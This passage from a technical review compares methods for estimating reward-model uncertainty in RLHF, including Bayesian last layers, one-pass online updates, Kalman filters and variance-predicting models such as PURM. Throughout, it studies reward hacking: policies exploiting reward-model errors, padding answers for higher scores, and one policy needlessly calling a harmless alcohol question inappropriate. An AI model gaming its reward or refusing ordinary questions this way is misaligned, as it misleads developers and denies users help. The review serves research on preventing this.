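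*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, February 2024) applied this method to reward models. It used the same gold model and policy size as Coste and colleagues, with a proxy of only 70 million parameters. The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Best-of-n then selected the response with the highest proxy score after subtracting a multiple of the score's standard deviation or variance.

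Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties improved it considerably, and the variance penalty may have done slightly better at low KL divergence. The penalties also increased with n, as expected if selection favours responses unlike the training data. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single reward model, and adding Laplace variances to the ensemble improved it further.

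The combined version probably underestimates the uncertainty because Yang and colleagues treat the members' errors as independent, dividing the sum of their variances by the square of the number of members. All members learn from the same comparisons, so they share much of the error due to limited data. With five members, the standard deviation could be too small by a factor of up to 2.2, although tuning the penalty can compensate for a constant factor.

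The paper's conclusion also claims the highest gold score in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but its results section covers only best-of-n. Those results also don't include a posterior over the last layer alone, so they don't show how much the adapters contributed.

Later work on Bayesian adapters has mostly concerned other language tasks. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, learn the uncertainty during fine-tuning, using about 1.2 times the usual training resources, and report reductions in calibration error of up to 84%. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, are sceptical of the usual tests, which come from the 2023 paper on adapters. On one of these tests, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw outputs by one constant, was often competitive with newer Bayesian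 methods.

In a reward model, dividing every score by the same constant can correct the predicted probabilities without changing which response best-of-n picks. Good calibration on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify overrated responses. Samplawski and colleagues also found that all the methods performed similarly once the training set was large enough. This suggests Bayesian adapters may bring little benefit on familiar responses when a reward model is trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

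## Updating a reward model one comparison at a time

Fitting a Bayesian last layer takes several passes over the comparisons because each iteration of Newton's method uses all of them. A chatbot that learns from its users may have to delete each comparison after using it once. Its reward model then has to update its reward estimates and their error bars from the newest comparison and a summary of the earlier ones.

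### Why the log loss needs old comparisons

If annotators gave numerical scores and a linear head fitted them by least squares, updating the reward model would be easy. The system could add each example to two running sums, one of the products of the features with each other and one of the products of features and scores, and then delete the example. These sums would be enough to compute the exact fit.

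The log loss has no such sums. Let z be the first response's embedding minus the second's, and let y be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the comparison's loss is

(σ(zᵀθ) − y) z.

Since θ is inside the logistic function, each comparison's contribution changes differently when θ changes, and recomputing it requires z. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid this. An earlier version of the paper, *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (2025), estimates the computation needed for maximum likelihood, which picks the θ with the lowest total log loss. Each optimisation step uses all T comparisons, and a sufficiently accurate fit takes on the order of log T steps, so the computation for one fit grows as T log T. Refitting after every new comparison raises the total to T² log T.

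Few developers would refit that often, but even refitting after every 1,000 comparisons adds up. Over a stream of 62,000 comparisons, the model would process about 2 million comparisons, including repeats, multiplied by the number of optimisation steps in each fit. A one-pass method processes only 62,000. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent can also process each comparison once, but it doesn't record which directions in the embedding space the earlier comparisons covered.

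### A quadratic summary of the past

Li and colleagues build on an observation that Faury and colleagues made in 2022, that a quadratic function approximates the sum of past log losses well. Faury and colleagues' update chooses the θ that minimises

ℓₜ(θ) + (1/2η) · (θ − θₜ)ᵀHₜ(θ − θₜ),

where ℓₜ is the log loss on the new comparison, θₜ the current estimate and η a step size. The second term stands in for all the earlier comparisons. It makes moving θ expensive in directions that they covered and cheap in other directions. Methods that measure distance in a way suited to the problem, as Hₜ does here, belong to a family called mirror descent.

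This minimisation has no closed-form solution, so it needs an inner loop for every comparison. Li and colleagues replace ℓₜ with its second-order approximation around θₜ, which leaves a single step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (Hₜ + η wₜzₜzₜᵀ)⁻¹ (pₜ − yₜ) zₜ.

Here pₜ = σ(zₜᵀθₜ) is the predicted probability and wₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) is the curvature weight. If the step leads outside a permitted range of weights, the algorithm moves θ back to the nearest permitted point. It then adds the comparison to the running matrix,

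Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + w′ₜzₜzₜᵀ,

and deletes it. The weight w′ₜ is the curvature at θₜ₊₁, the look-ahead point that the update has just reached. The matrix starts at λI, so it has the same form as the Laplace curvature matrix, except that each comparison's weight stays at the value it had when the comparison arrived.

The earlier example of ten wins, with a prior variance of 1, shows the effect when the comparisons arrive one at a time. With a step size of 1, the first win moves the estimate from 0 to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The curvature at 0.4 is 0.240 instead of 0.25, so the precision grows from 1 to 1.240. Repeating this for the other nine wins gives the second row of the table.

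| Method | Estimated difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation to all ten labels | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| One pass, curvature at the look-ahead point | 1.57 | 0.35 |
| One pass, curvature at the old estimate | 1.55 | 0.34 |
| Committee of ten experts | 1.46 | 0.29 |

The one-pass update does better than the committee because it starts each comparison from an estimate that includes the earlier wins. Its variance is still 16% too small because the first few labels arrived when the estimate was near zero and a label seemed informative, and the algorithm can't lower their weights afterwards. The look-ahead point corrects only a little of this error.

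### A confidence region from the running matrix

The matrix also bounds the error of the estimate. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* satisfy

(θ* − θₜ)ᵀHₜ(θ* − θₜ) ≤ βₜ²

at every time t, where βₜ grows as √d · (log(t/δ))² and d is the number of features. For two responses whose embeddings differ by u, the error in the estimated difference in reward is then at most

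βₜ · √(uᵀHₜ⁻¹u).

The square root is the kind of standard deviation a Laplace approximation gives. The multiplier βₜ is large because the bound must hold for every pair of responses at every time, including pairs that an optimiser finds by searching for errors. With 4,096 features, √d alone is 64.

However, the theory is too loose for a language model. It requires a starting precision of λ = 84√2 · η(dL² + BL³), where L is the greatest length of an embedding and B is the greatest permitted length of θ. If d is 4,096, L is 1 and rewards can differ by up to 5 points, λ is about 1.9 million. One comparison can add at most 1 to the precision in any direction, so even 62,000 comparisons about the same feature would raise it by only 3%. With the constants in the proof, the confidence region would still contain every permitted value of θ. A developer would have to choose a much smaller λ and treat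 the matrix as an approximate posterior without a guarantee.

### Costs, guarantees and the non-linearity coefficient

The next table shows only how the computing resources in Li and colleagues' analysis grow with the number of comparisons T. It omits the effect of the number of features.

| Setting | Time, maximum likelihood | Time, one pass | Storage, maximum likelihood | Storage, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
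| Fixed dataset | T log T | T | T | T |
| System chooses which comparisons to label | T² log T | T | T | constant |
| Learning from users after deployment | T² log T | T | T | constant |

The algorithm uses the matrix differently in each setting. With a fixed dataset, it chooses the policy with the highest estimated average reward after subtracting β times the uncertainty of that average. When it can choose what to label, it picks the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. After deployment, it shows each user the response with the highest estimated reward and a second response chosen for its high estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. It adds a bonus here instead of subtracting a penalty because the user's choice will reduce the uncertainty.

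The statistical guarantees depend on κ, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), which Li and colleagues call the non-linearity coefficient. The larger κ is, the less can be learned from a label about the size of a difference in reward. It rises from 150 to about 22,000 when the largest possible difference increases from 5 points to 10. Earlier analyses of maximum likelihood bounded the estimation error by a multiple of κ√d, whereas Li and colleagues' bound is proportional to √(κd), which is about 12 times smaller when κ is 150. Both are upper limits, so the actual errors may not differ by that much. Much of the gain comes from including the curvature weights when measuring the error, which a Laplace approximation after maximum likelihood also does.

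When the system chooses what to label, the bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one is proportional to d√(κ/T), as it is for Das and colleagues' method. With 4,096 features and κ = 150, even ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 100 million comparisons for this bound to fall below 5 points, the largest possible shortfall. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* argues that all earlier online methods need exponentially more comparisons as the range of rewards grows. This matters most for questions with an objectively correct answer, where preferences are lopsided. The paper proposes an algorithm for which the number of comparisons grows only polynomially.

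### Llama-3-8B without the matrix

Li and colleagues tested the method on reward models built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 4,096 features. They judged the matrix too computationally demanding to maintain at this size, so they approximated each step with a few products of the new comparison's curvature and a vector. They replaced the accumulated curvature with a single number that rises during training. This number slows learning equally in every direction, whether thousands of comparisons have covered a feature or none have. It also depends on the fraction of the data processed so far, which is unknown on an open-ended stream.

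They also replaced the uncertainty estimate with a rule that ranks responses by predicted reward and pairs the highest with the lowest for labelling. These experiments therefore test a fast optimiser and this rule, but not an uncertainty estimate.

Maintaining the exact matrix might have been practical. If only a linear head is trained, updating the inverse of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for one comparison takes about 34 million multiplications, while running a single token through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion.

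In one test, each method could learn from only 6,400 UltraFeedback comparisons. The table gives training time in seconds and accuracy on held-out comparisons, with error margins of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

| Method | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama time | Qwen accuracy (%) | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random comparisons | 69.5 | 4,876 | 67.4 | 4,653 |
| Maximum likelihood, chosen comparisons | 69.8 | 4,982 | 67.3 | 4,701 |
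| One pass, random comparisons | 69.0 | 1,456 | 66.8 | 1,312 |
| One pass, chosen comparisons | 70.4 | 1,489 | 67.1 | 1,325 |

The one-pass method was more than three times as fast and about as accurate. Choosing comparisons improved its result by 1.4 points on Llama, but on Qwen the difference was within the error margins. With 30,000 random UltraFeedback comparisons, the one-pass Llama model reached a lower loss and higher held-out accuracy than one trained by stochastic gradient descent.

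Li and colleagues also simulated deployment by processing the dataset in 20 successive chunks. Pairing the top response with another high-scoring one earned a higher average reward than pairing it with the runner-up or the worst response, or choosing both responses at random. Because all the chunks came from the same dataset, the experiment tested sequential learning with stable preferences.

### A Kalman filter for network weights

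*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) maintains a posterior as comparisons arrive. Its method, PreferenceEKF, uses the extended Kalman filter, which engineers developed to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the reward-model weights take the place of the object's unknown position, and each preference label is treated as a noisy measurement.

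The filter describes the weights by a mean m and a covariance matrix P. Before each comparison, a prediction step allows for the possibility that the weights have changed. The mean stays the same, and the covariance grows:

P ← P + Q,

where Q is the assumed covariance of the change. After the label y arrives, an update step compares it with the predicted probability p. The prediction is a curved function of the weights, so the filter replaces it with its tangent at m, which is what "extended" refers to. If s is the gradient of p with respect to the weights and v the assumed variance of the label noise, the update is

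K = Ps / (sᵀPs + v), m ← m + K(y − p), P ← P − KsᵀP.

The vector K, called the gain, determines how much each weight moves in response to a surprising label. Weights with a large variance move more.

For a linear head with Q = 0 and v = p(1 − p), this moves the mean exactly as Li and colleagues' update does with a step size of 1. It differs only in evaluating the curvature at the old estimate, so it gives the third row of the ten-wins table. Zhou and Biyik instead fix v in advance. If they set it to ¼, the correct value for an even comparison, a comparison with p = 0.95 would count for only about a fifth of what it should.

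The covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which is too many even for a small network. Zhou and Biyik therefore restrict the weights to a low-dimensional subspace,

θ = Ac + θ₀,

and run the filter on the coordinates c. They obtain θ₀ by ordinary training on a small initial set of comparisons. The columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during that training, found by singular value decomposition. With 200 coordinates, P has 40,000 entries. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, which for a robot state of 17 numbers means about 5,400 weights and a full covariance matrix of 29 million entries.

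Random directions can replace the ones learned from the initial training. They require no initial data, and they worked as well or better when the subspace was large enough. With either kind, the posterior assigns zero probability to weight changes outside the subspace. If scoring an unfamiliar input correctly requires such a change, the filter cannot make it, and its uncertainty estimate does not account for it.

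### Results on robots and mazes

PreferenceEKF has so far been tested on control tasks, not language models. The main experiments used 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour that includes simulated running robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen and navigation through mazes. Each comparison paired two 50-step recordings, and a recording's reward was the sum of its states' rewards. The preference labels were generated from the benchmark's true rewards using the Bradley–Terry formula.

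Each method could request only 60 labels and chose them by information gain, which is the entropy of the predicted label minus the average entropy across the sampled reward models. With two sampled models, the gain is zero if both give a probability of 0.5 and 0.53 bits if one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9. The measure therefore favours comparisons with high epistemic uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with a five-member ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and a sampling method for the last layer. Averaged over the 12 tasks and 12 random seeds, it predicted held-out labels at least as well as each of them, measured by log-likelihood. After each new label, the other four methods retrained on all the labels collected so far, while PreferenceEKF processed only the new one. It was about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than forty times as fast as the last-layer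 sampler.

It also had the lowest expected calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), behind the ensemble. This part of the evidence is thin because it comes from one walking-robot task and three seeds.

For V-D4RL, a version of the benchmark with camera images, Zhou and Biyik replaced the images with embeddings from a pretrained network because raw pixels made the update too computationally demanding. They describe the results as promising. With labels from crowd workers instead of simulated ones, none of the five methods predicted held-out labels well. They attribute this to annotators with different preferences, which a single Gaussian posterior can't represent. They also say it is unclear whether a subspace would work for reward models the size of large language models.

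### Keeping a buffer of recent comparisons

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, also update a reward model as feedback arrives, but they keep some of the old comparisons. Their model is a small network on top of frozen embeddings from Google DeepMind's Gemini Nano language model. It is an epistemic neural network, meaning that it also takes a random index as input. With a fixed index, it behaves like an ordinary reward model, so drawing many indices gives a sample of reward functions. The variance of these functions' scores measures epistemic uncertainty.

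Training minimises the log loss averaged over indices, plus a penalty for moving the weights away from their random starting values. This penalty keeps the reward functions different where the comparisons do not determine the reward. In each round, the system collects 32 new labels and adds them to a buffer of the 3,200 most recent comparisons, then trains on random batches from the buffer.

A fixed-size buffer also needs only constant storage. With 4,096 features, the feature differences for 3,200 comparisons take 52 megabytes, less than the one-pass matrix. Even 62,000 comparisons fit in about a gigabyte, so memory is rarely a reason to discard comparisons when training a small head on a frozen backbone. The one-pass methods matter more when rules forbid keeping users' data, or when a device has too little computing power to retrain.

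Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidates for each prompt, and the system picked two of them. The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two random indices and picks the response with the highest reward under each. It needed far fewer labels to reach high performance than comparing two random responses did. It also beat the best rule without uncertainty estimates and a rule that picked the pair with the most uncertain label. The latter rule can waste labels on responses already known to be poor.

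This result is more favourable to uncertainty-based selection than that of Gleave and Irving, whose ensembles did not beat random selection. Gleave and Irving chose from a fixed set of existing pairs, while Dwaracherla and colleagues compared responses that might be the best of 100. Dwaracherla and colleagues got their labels from a simulated annotator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro.

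### Order effects and drifting preferences

The order in which comparisons arrive does not affect an exact posterior, but it does affect one-pass approximations. Suppose that one response wins ten comparisons and then loses ten, with the same prior as before. Fitting all twenty labels together gives a difference in reward of 0 with a variance of 0.17. Li and colleagues' update, again with a step size of 1, gives −0.14 with a variance of 0.20. If the losses come first, the estimate is +0.14. The gap between the two estimates is smaller than one standard deviation, but the estimate always shifts toward the most recent labels. Shuffling a stored dataset would remove most of this effect, but a stream cannot be shuffled.

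If preferences have changed, recent labels should outweigh older ones by much more than this. Suppose users prefer concise answers in 70% of the first 1,000 comparisons, but then their taste reverses and they prefer them in only 30% of the next 100. A model that weights all labels equally would lower its predicted probability from 0.70 to about 0.66. Its estimate of the difference in reward would be off by about 24 times its own standard deviation, because it treats every label as evidence about one unchanging preference.

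The covariance Q in the Kalman filter addresses this by making older labels count for less. If Q adds 0.01 to the variance before each comparison, and the comparisons are about evenly split, the variance settles at about 0.2. Each new label then removes about 5% of the remaining error, so the estimate reflects roughly the last 20 comparisons. But the variance also grows for features that no recent comparison covers. After 100 comparisons about cooking, the variance for tax law would have grown by 1, which equals the prior variance in these examples, even if nobody's views on tax law had changed.

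Dwaracherla and colleagues' buffer has a similar effect, because comparisons drop out after 100 rounds. Li and colleagues' running matrix has no such mechanism, so its precision only grows. Zhou and Biyik suggest that their method can adapt to changing conditions, but the true rewards in their D4RL experiments never changed. None of the experiments in these three papers shows how to choose the rate of forgetting.

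### Retrained backbones and accumulated error

Developers may also want to retrain the backbone so that it represents new topics better, but retraining can change what the features behind the running matrix mean. Suppose that after many comparisons about length, the matrix gives the weight on a length feature a standard deviation of 0.01. If retraining replaces that feature with a new one, such as whether a citation is genuine, the matrix will still give its weight a standard deviation of 0.01, even though none of the comparisons were relevant to the new feature.

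A system that stored the original text could compute new embeddings and refit, but one that deleted the text has to keep the old backbone or start again with wide error bars. Li and colleagues identify changing features as an open problem. PreferenceEKF covers all layers of its network, so the features can change within the subspace, but replacing θ₀ or A would invalidate its posterior in the same way.

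Approximation errors can also build up while the backbone stays fixed. The variance in the ten-wins example was too small because early labels kept weights that were too high. This error fades on a long stream with stable preferences, since most labels arrive when the estimate is already close to its final value. A more lasting problem is that the amount each update shrinks the variance depends only on the predicted probability, not on whether the prediction was right. The error bars therefore keep narrowing even if one user submits the same judgement a hundred times, or if the true reward is not a linear function of the features.

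A stream offers a simple way to detect this, because every new comparison is unseen until the model updates on it. Recording the model's predicted probability before each update gives a running test of its calibration on current users. Like any test on held-out comparisons, this provides little evidence about calibration on the responses that an optimiser might find.

### Optimising against a model that keeps learning

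None of the three studies measured reward hacking directly. Li and colleagues report accuracy, average reward and win rates between estimators, but do not track a gold score as optimisation increases. Zhou and Biyik trained control policies on the average reward from their sampled reward models, with no penalty for uncertainty. Policies from all the methods performed about equally well, and either matched policies trained on the true rewards or did slightly worse. The training used only recorded behaviour, so the policies could not explore freely and find inputs that the reward model scored too highly. Zhou and Biyik leave using the posterior to counter reward hacking to future work.

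Dwaracherla and colleagues come closest to the gold-model test. They used the learned reward to pick the best of 100 responses. The simulated annotator, whose scores the reward model never saw directly, then compared these picks with ordinary Gemini Nano responses. But they fixed the number of candidates at 100, which limits the KL divergence to at most 3.6. They would have needed to vary that number, as Gao and colleagues did, to show whether the true score eventually falls.

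Their way of collecting labels may still reduce reward hacking. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of response, double Thompson sampling is likely to choose one for comparison, and the annotator's label then corrects the error, even if all the sampled reward functions share it. This works only for responses that the current language model produces. Further optimisation can lead to new kinds of response, for which the reward model will have no labels until annotators see them.

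## Reward models that predict their own variance

Most of the methods so far estimate uncertainty from several ensemble members, several experts or a matrix that sums over past comparisons. A simpler design gives one network two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Developers can train both outputs on ordinary small batches, however large the dataset is, and score a response in one pass through the network, but it is hard to know what s measures.

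### Averaging over two noisy rewards

PURM, the model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, treats the reward of each response as a random draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. The difference z between two such draws is also Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². The probability of a preference is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over z:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[σ(z)], with z ~ N(μ₁ − μ₂, s₁² + s₂²).

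This average has no closed form, so training samples values of z, averages σ(z) and minimises the usual log loss. This requires changing at most ten lines per function in standard training code.

Suppose the first response's mean reward is 2 points higher than the second's. The probability that the first is preferred is 0.88 if both standard deviations are zero, and about 0.78 if the difference has a variance of 4. The wider distribution raises the loss slightly when the label agrees with the prediction and lowers it by more when the label disagrees. With the means held fixed, it lowers the average loss once more than about one in six such labels disagree. So the predicted standard deviation s tends to grow where the model is often wrong on its training comparisons.

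The predicted variance does not depend on the amount of data. The best-fitting probability is 0.7 whether a response wins 7 of 10 comparisons or 700 of 1,000, but a posterior variance would be about a hundred times smaller in the second case.

### A penalty based on overlap

PURM does not subtract s from the reward. Its designers argue that a response with a large s may still be easy to tell apart from others if its mean is far from theirs. They therefore measure how much two reward distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

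B = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distant ones. The uncertainty u of a response is its average overlap with up to a million responses that the policy produced earlier in training. The policy maximises μ − λu, with λ = 10.

The penalty behaves oddly for a measure of caution. In the example below, every earlier response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

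| New response | Overlap u | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 0.77 | −7.7 |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| Mean −4, standard deviation 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

A response with an unusually high score gets almost no penalty, even though an optimiser is most likely to have found an error there. Its lead over an ordinary response grows from 4 points to 12.6. Tripling the standard deviation of an average response lowers its penalty, and a response with a mean of −4 ends up with a higher score than one with a mean of 0. The size of these effects depends on the spread of the means relative to the standard deviations.

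### PPO against the ensembles

The PURM team trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four public preference datasets (ChatArena, AlpacaFarm's human preferences, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF). They then optimised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with PPO, using prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with those of GPT-4o. A later peak in the win rate means the reward model resisted hacking for longer. The plain ensemble had five separately trained members, and the split-data ensemble is the one by Yan and colleagues.

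| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy (%) | Step of peak win rate | Peak win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 82.9 | 640 | 49.1 |
| Ensemble, mean | 84.8 | 896 | 47.0 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 82.4 | 896 | 50.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 84.0 | 896 | 47.8 |
| Split-data ensemble | 81.4 | 832 | 40.7 |
| Single model, augmented data | 82.5 | 576 | 49.2 |
| PURM | 84.2 | 960 | 54.7 |

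The policy's win rate before training was 14.6%. PURM reached the highest peak, and did so last, using about a fifth of the plain ensemble's compute. Every step in the table is a multiple of 64, which suggests the team evaluated the policies every 64 steps, so PURM may have peaked only one evaluation later than the plain ensemble. Its lead of 4.4 percentage points over the ensemble minimum is more substantial, but the paper gives no error margins because repeating the runs was too expensive.

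The sample responses show one hack that PURM avoided. When asked how much alcohol one can drink per day, the policy trained on a single reward model called the question inappropriate and listed legal consequences, while the PURM policy discussed recommended limits. The test was less able to detect padding because the judge was instructed not to penalize long responses.

Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as the single reward model, so the gain came from the penalty, not from the second output alone. Penalising s directly gave a lower peak than penalising the overlap. It is unclear why penalising the overlap worked better, given how the overlap treats high scores.

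### What comparisons leave undetermined

The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of the two responses in a comparison, but the comparison supplies only one label. Under PURM's formula, a difference of 1 between the means with no variance gives a probability of about 0.73, and so does a difference of 2 with a variance of 7.6. Distinguishing these cases would require other comparisons involving the same responses, and most responses appear in only one.

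Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that the problem is worse in the Thurstone model, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It has the same form as Chu and Ghahramani's likelihood, but with a separate variance for each response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. PURM's logistic function has a fixed width, which in principle sets the scale, but only weakly when the standard deviations are large.

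The scale of the rewards can change the ranking when the score includes the variance. Suppose one response has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Under μ − 0.5s², they score 1.5 and 0.9, so the first ranks higher. Multiplying the means and standard deviations by 10 changes the scores to −30 and −2.5, which reverses the ranking, although both versions of the model fit the comparisons equally well. The formula from Hahami and colleagues, which sets the weight on the variance from β, therefore needs a variance in known units.

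The constant can also differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether rewards are more uncertain for a question about tax law than for one about cooking. Any difference in s between the two questions comes from how the network generalises.

### Two anchors

To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add labels for individual responses. Each label records whether the response's quality exceeds a threshold, and there are two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. Under the Gaussian model, the probability of clearing threshold k is qₖ = Φ((μ − τₖ)/s). With zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), these two equations have one solution:

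s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that clears the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If it cleared the lower threshold 98% of the time instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

In simulations with known rewards and variances, the anchored model recovered both, while the Gaussian model without anchors did not. The paper also bounds the estimation error. The bound shrinks at a rate of n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes, α is the smoothness and d is the number of features. With 3,000 features and α = 2, halving the bound would take about 2^1,500 times as much data, so the bound offers no practical assurance for a language model.

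For real text, the team took the anchor labels from an existing Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 models that rated each response on six qualities. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores. The preference datasets had several judgements per comparison, and the training target was each response's share of the votes. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

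| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref (%) | Trained on HelpSteer3 (%) | Anchor source alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7 | 79.4 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9 | 77.7 | – |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2 | 78.7 | – |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4 | 79.9 | 86.1 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4 | 83.8 | 81.7 |

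Predicting a variance brought no consistent benefit without anchors. The anchors improved accuracy, but they also gave the model information from strong judges, and the comparison lacks a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same anchor labels. Copying the judges can't fully explain the improvement, because the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors and HelpSteer3 data was more accurate than its judge. The gains were small or absent on PPE-P, another preference benchmark. When trained on MultiPref, the Flash version reached 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the Bradley–Terry model with vote shares.

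The evidence on optimisation is more encouraging. Fang and colleagues scored responses with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses, selecting by a lower quantile of the predicted distribution, equivalent to subtracting a multiple of s from μ, gave higher gold scores. In PPO, gold scores stayed high throughout with the anchored models, but soon declined with the Gaussian model without anchors and the Bradley–Terry model with majority labels.

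Anchors also weakened the strong correlation between μ and s. If s were a linear function of μ, subtracting a multiple of s from μ could only preserve or reverse the ranking of responses.

The anchor labels don't quite match the theory, however. The theory assumes that a response clears a threshold with a probability that reflects the spread in its quality. In the experiments, each response has one score from an automatic scorer, and that score determines both labels. If the network could predict the scorer perfectly, the anchor loss would push s towards zero even where annotators disagree. In practice, s probably mixes annotator disagreement with the network's error in predicting the scorer.

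### Intervals calibrated on held-out ratings

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the scale problem by training on numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The network predicts a series of quantiles of the rating. For the 90% quantile, the loss adds 0.9 for each point by which the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high. The average loss is lowest when the prediction is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The predicted median serves as the reward.

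The quantiles divide the predicted distribution into slices of equal probability, and an interval is the narrowest run of m neighbouring slices. To choose m, Pan and colleagues hold out 20% of the training data and, for each held-out rating, find the smallest m whose interval covers it. With 1,000 held-out ratings and a target of 90%, they take the 901st smallest of these values and use it for every response. This method, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees at least 90% coverage on average for new ratings from the same distribution. Coverage could still vary by topic, for example 95% on six topics and 60% on a seventh.

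To test the method against others, Pan and colleagues had each one pick the half of the test responses it was most confident about, then measured how well it predicted those responses' ratings. The first three columns of figures give R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. CLEAR is a recent conformal method.

| Method | HelpSteer, R² | UltraFeedback, R² | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² | UltraFeedback, squared error |
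|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 1.481 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 | 0.949 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 | 0.473 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 | 0.406 |
| CLEAR | 0.521 | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.432 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 | 0.383 |

The new method did best on every measure, but R² exaggerates its lead over the ensemble. On UltraFeedback, the half chosen by the ensemble had a squared error two thirds lower than a random half. The ensemble's R² barely rose because the true ratings in that half also varied much less, with a variance of 1.3 instead of 3.4. By squared error, the new method's advantage over the ensemble is 19%. Each method also makes its own predictions, so the test mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The test doesn't check how often the intervals contain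 the true rating.

For policy training, the paper modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each one according to its advantage, (r − m)/S. Here m and S are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Pan and colleagues convert each interval's width into a noise variance vᵢ and subtract the average of these from S² to get a signal variance V. The new advantage is

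Aᵢ = V / (V + vᵢ) · (rᵢ − m) / √V.

They illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, a padded one gets 20, and the group mean is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the padded answer and 1 for the others, the new formula lowers the padded answer's advantage to about +0.20, but it also lowers the good answer's to −0.33. The padded answer's score still counts fully towards the group mean, so the policy still learns to avoid the good answer.

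The formula also divides the full width of the interval by 1.64, but 1.64 is the number of standard deviations in half of a 90% Gaussian interval, so the noise variance is four times too large. The abstract claims the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments test only rating prediction. The paper leaves the effect on policy training to future work.

### Unfamiliar text or disputed labels

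Hahami and colleagues point out that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty. The training losses in this section give little reason to expect that it does, because they only fit s to the spread of the labels in the training data. For kinds of text missing from that data, s is whatever the network extrapolates.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) offers the only direct evidence that predicted uncertainty grows on data unlike the training data. It compared the chat section of RewardBench with five such datasets, covering mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. PURM's average uncertainty was higher on all five, while the plain and split-data ensembles gave similar values on every dataset. In another test, which reversed a share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half of them were reversed and then fell, as a measure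 of label noise should.

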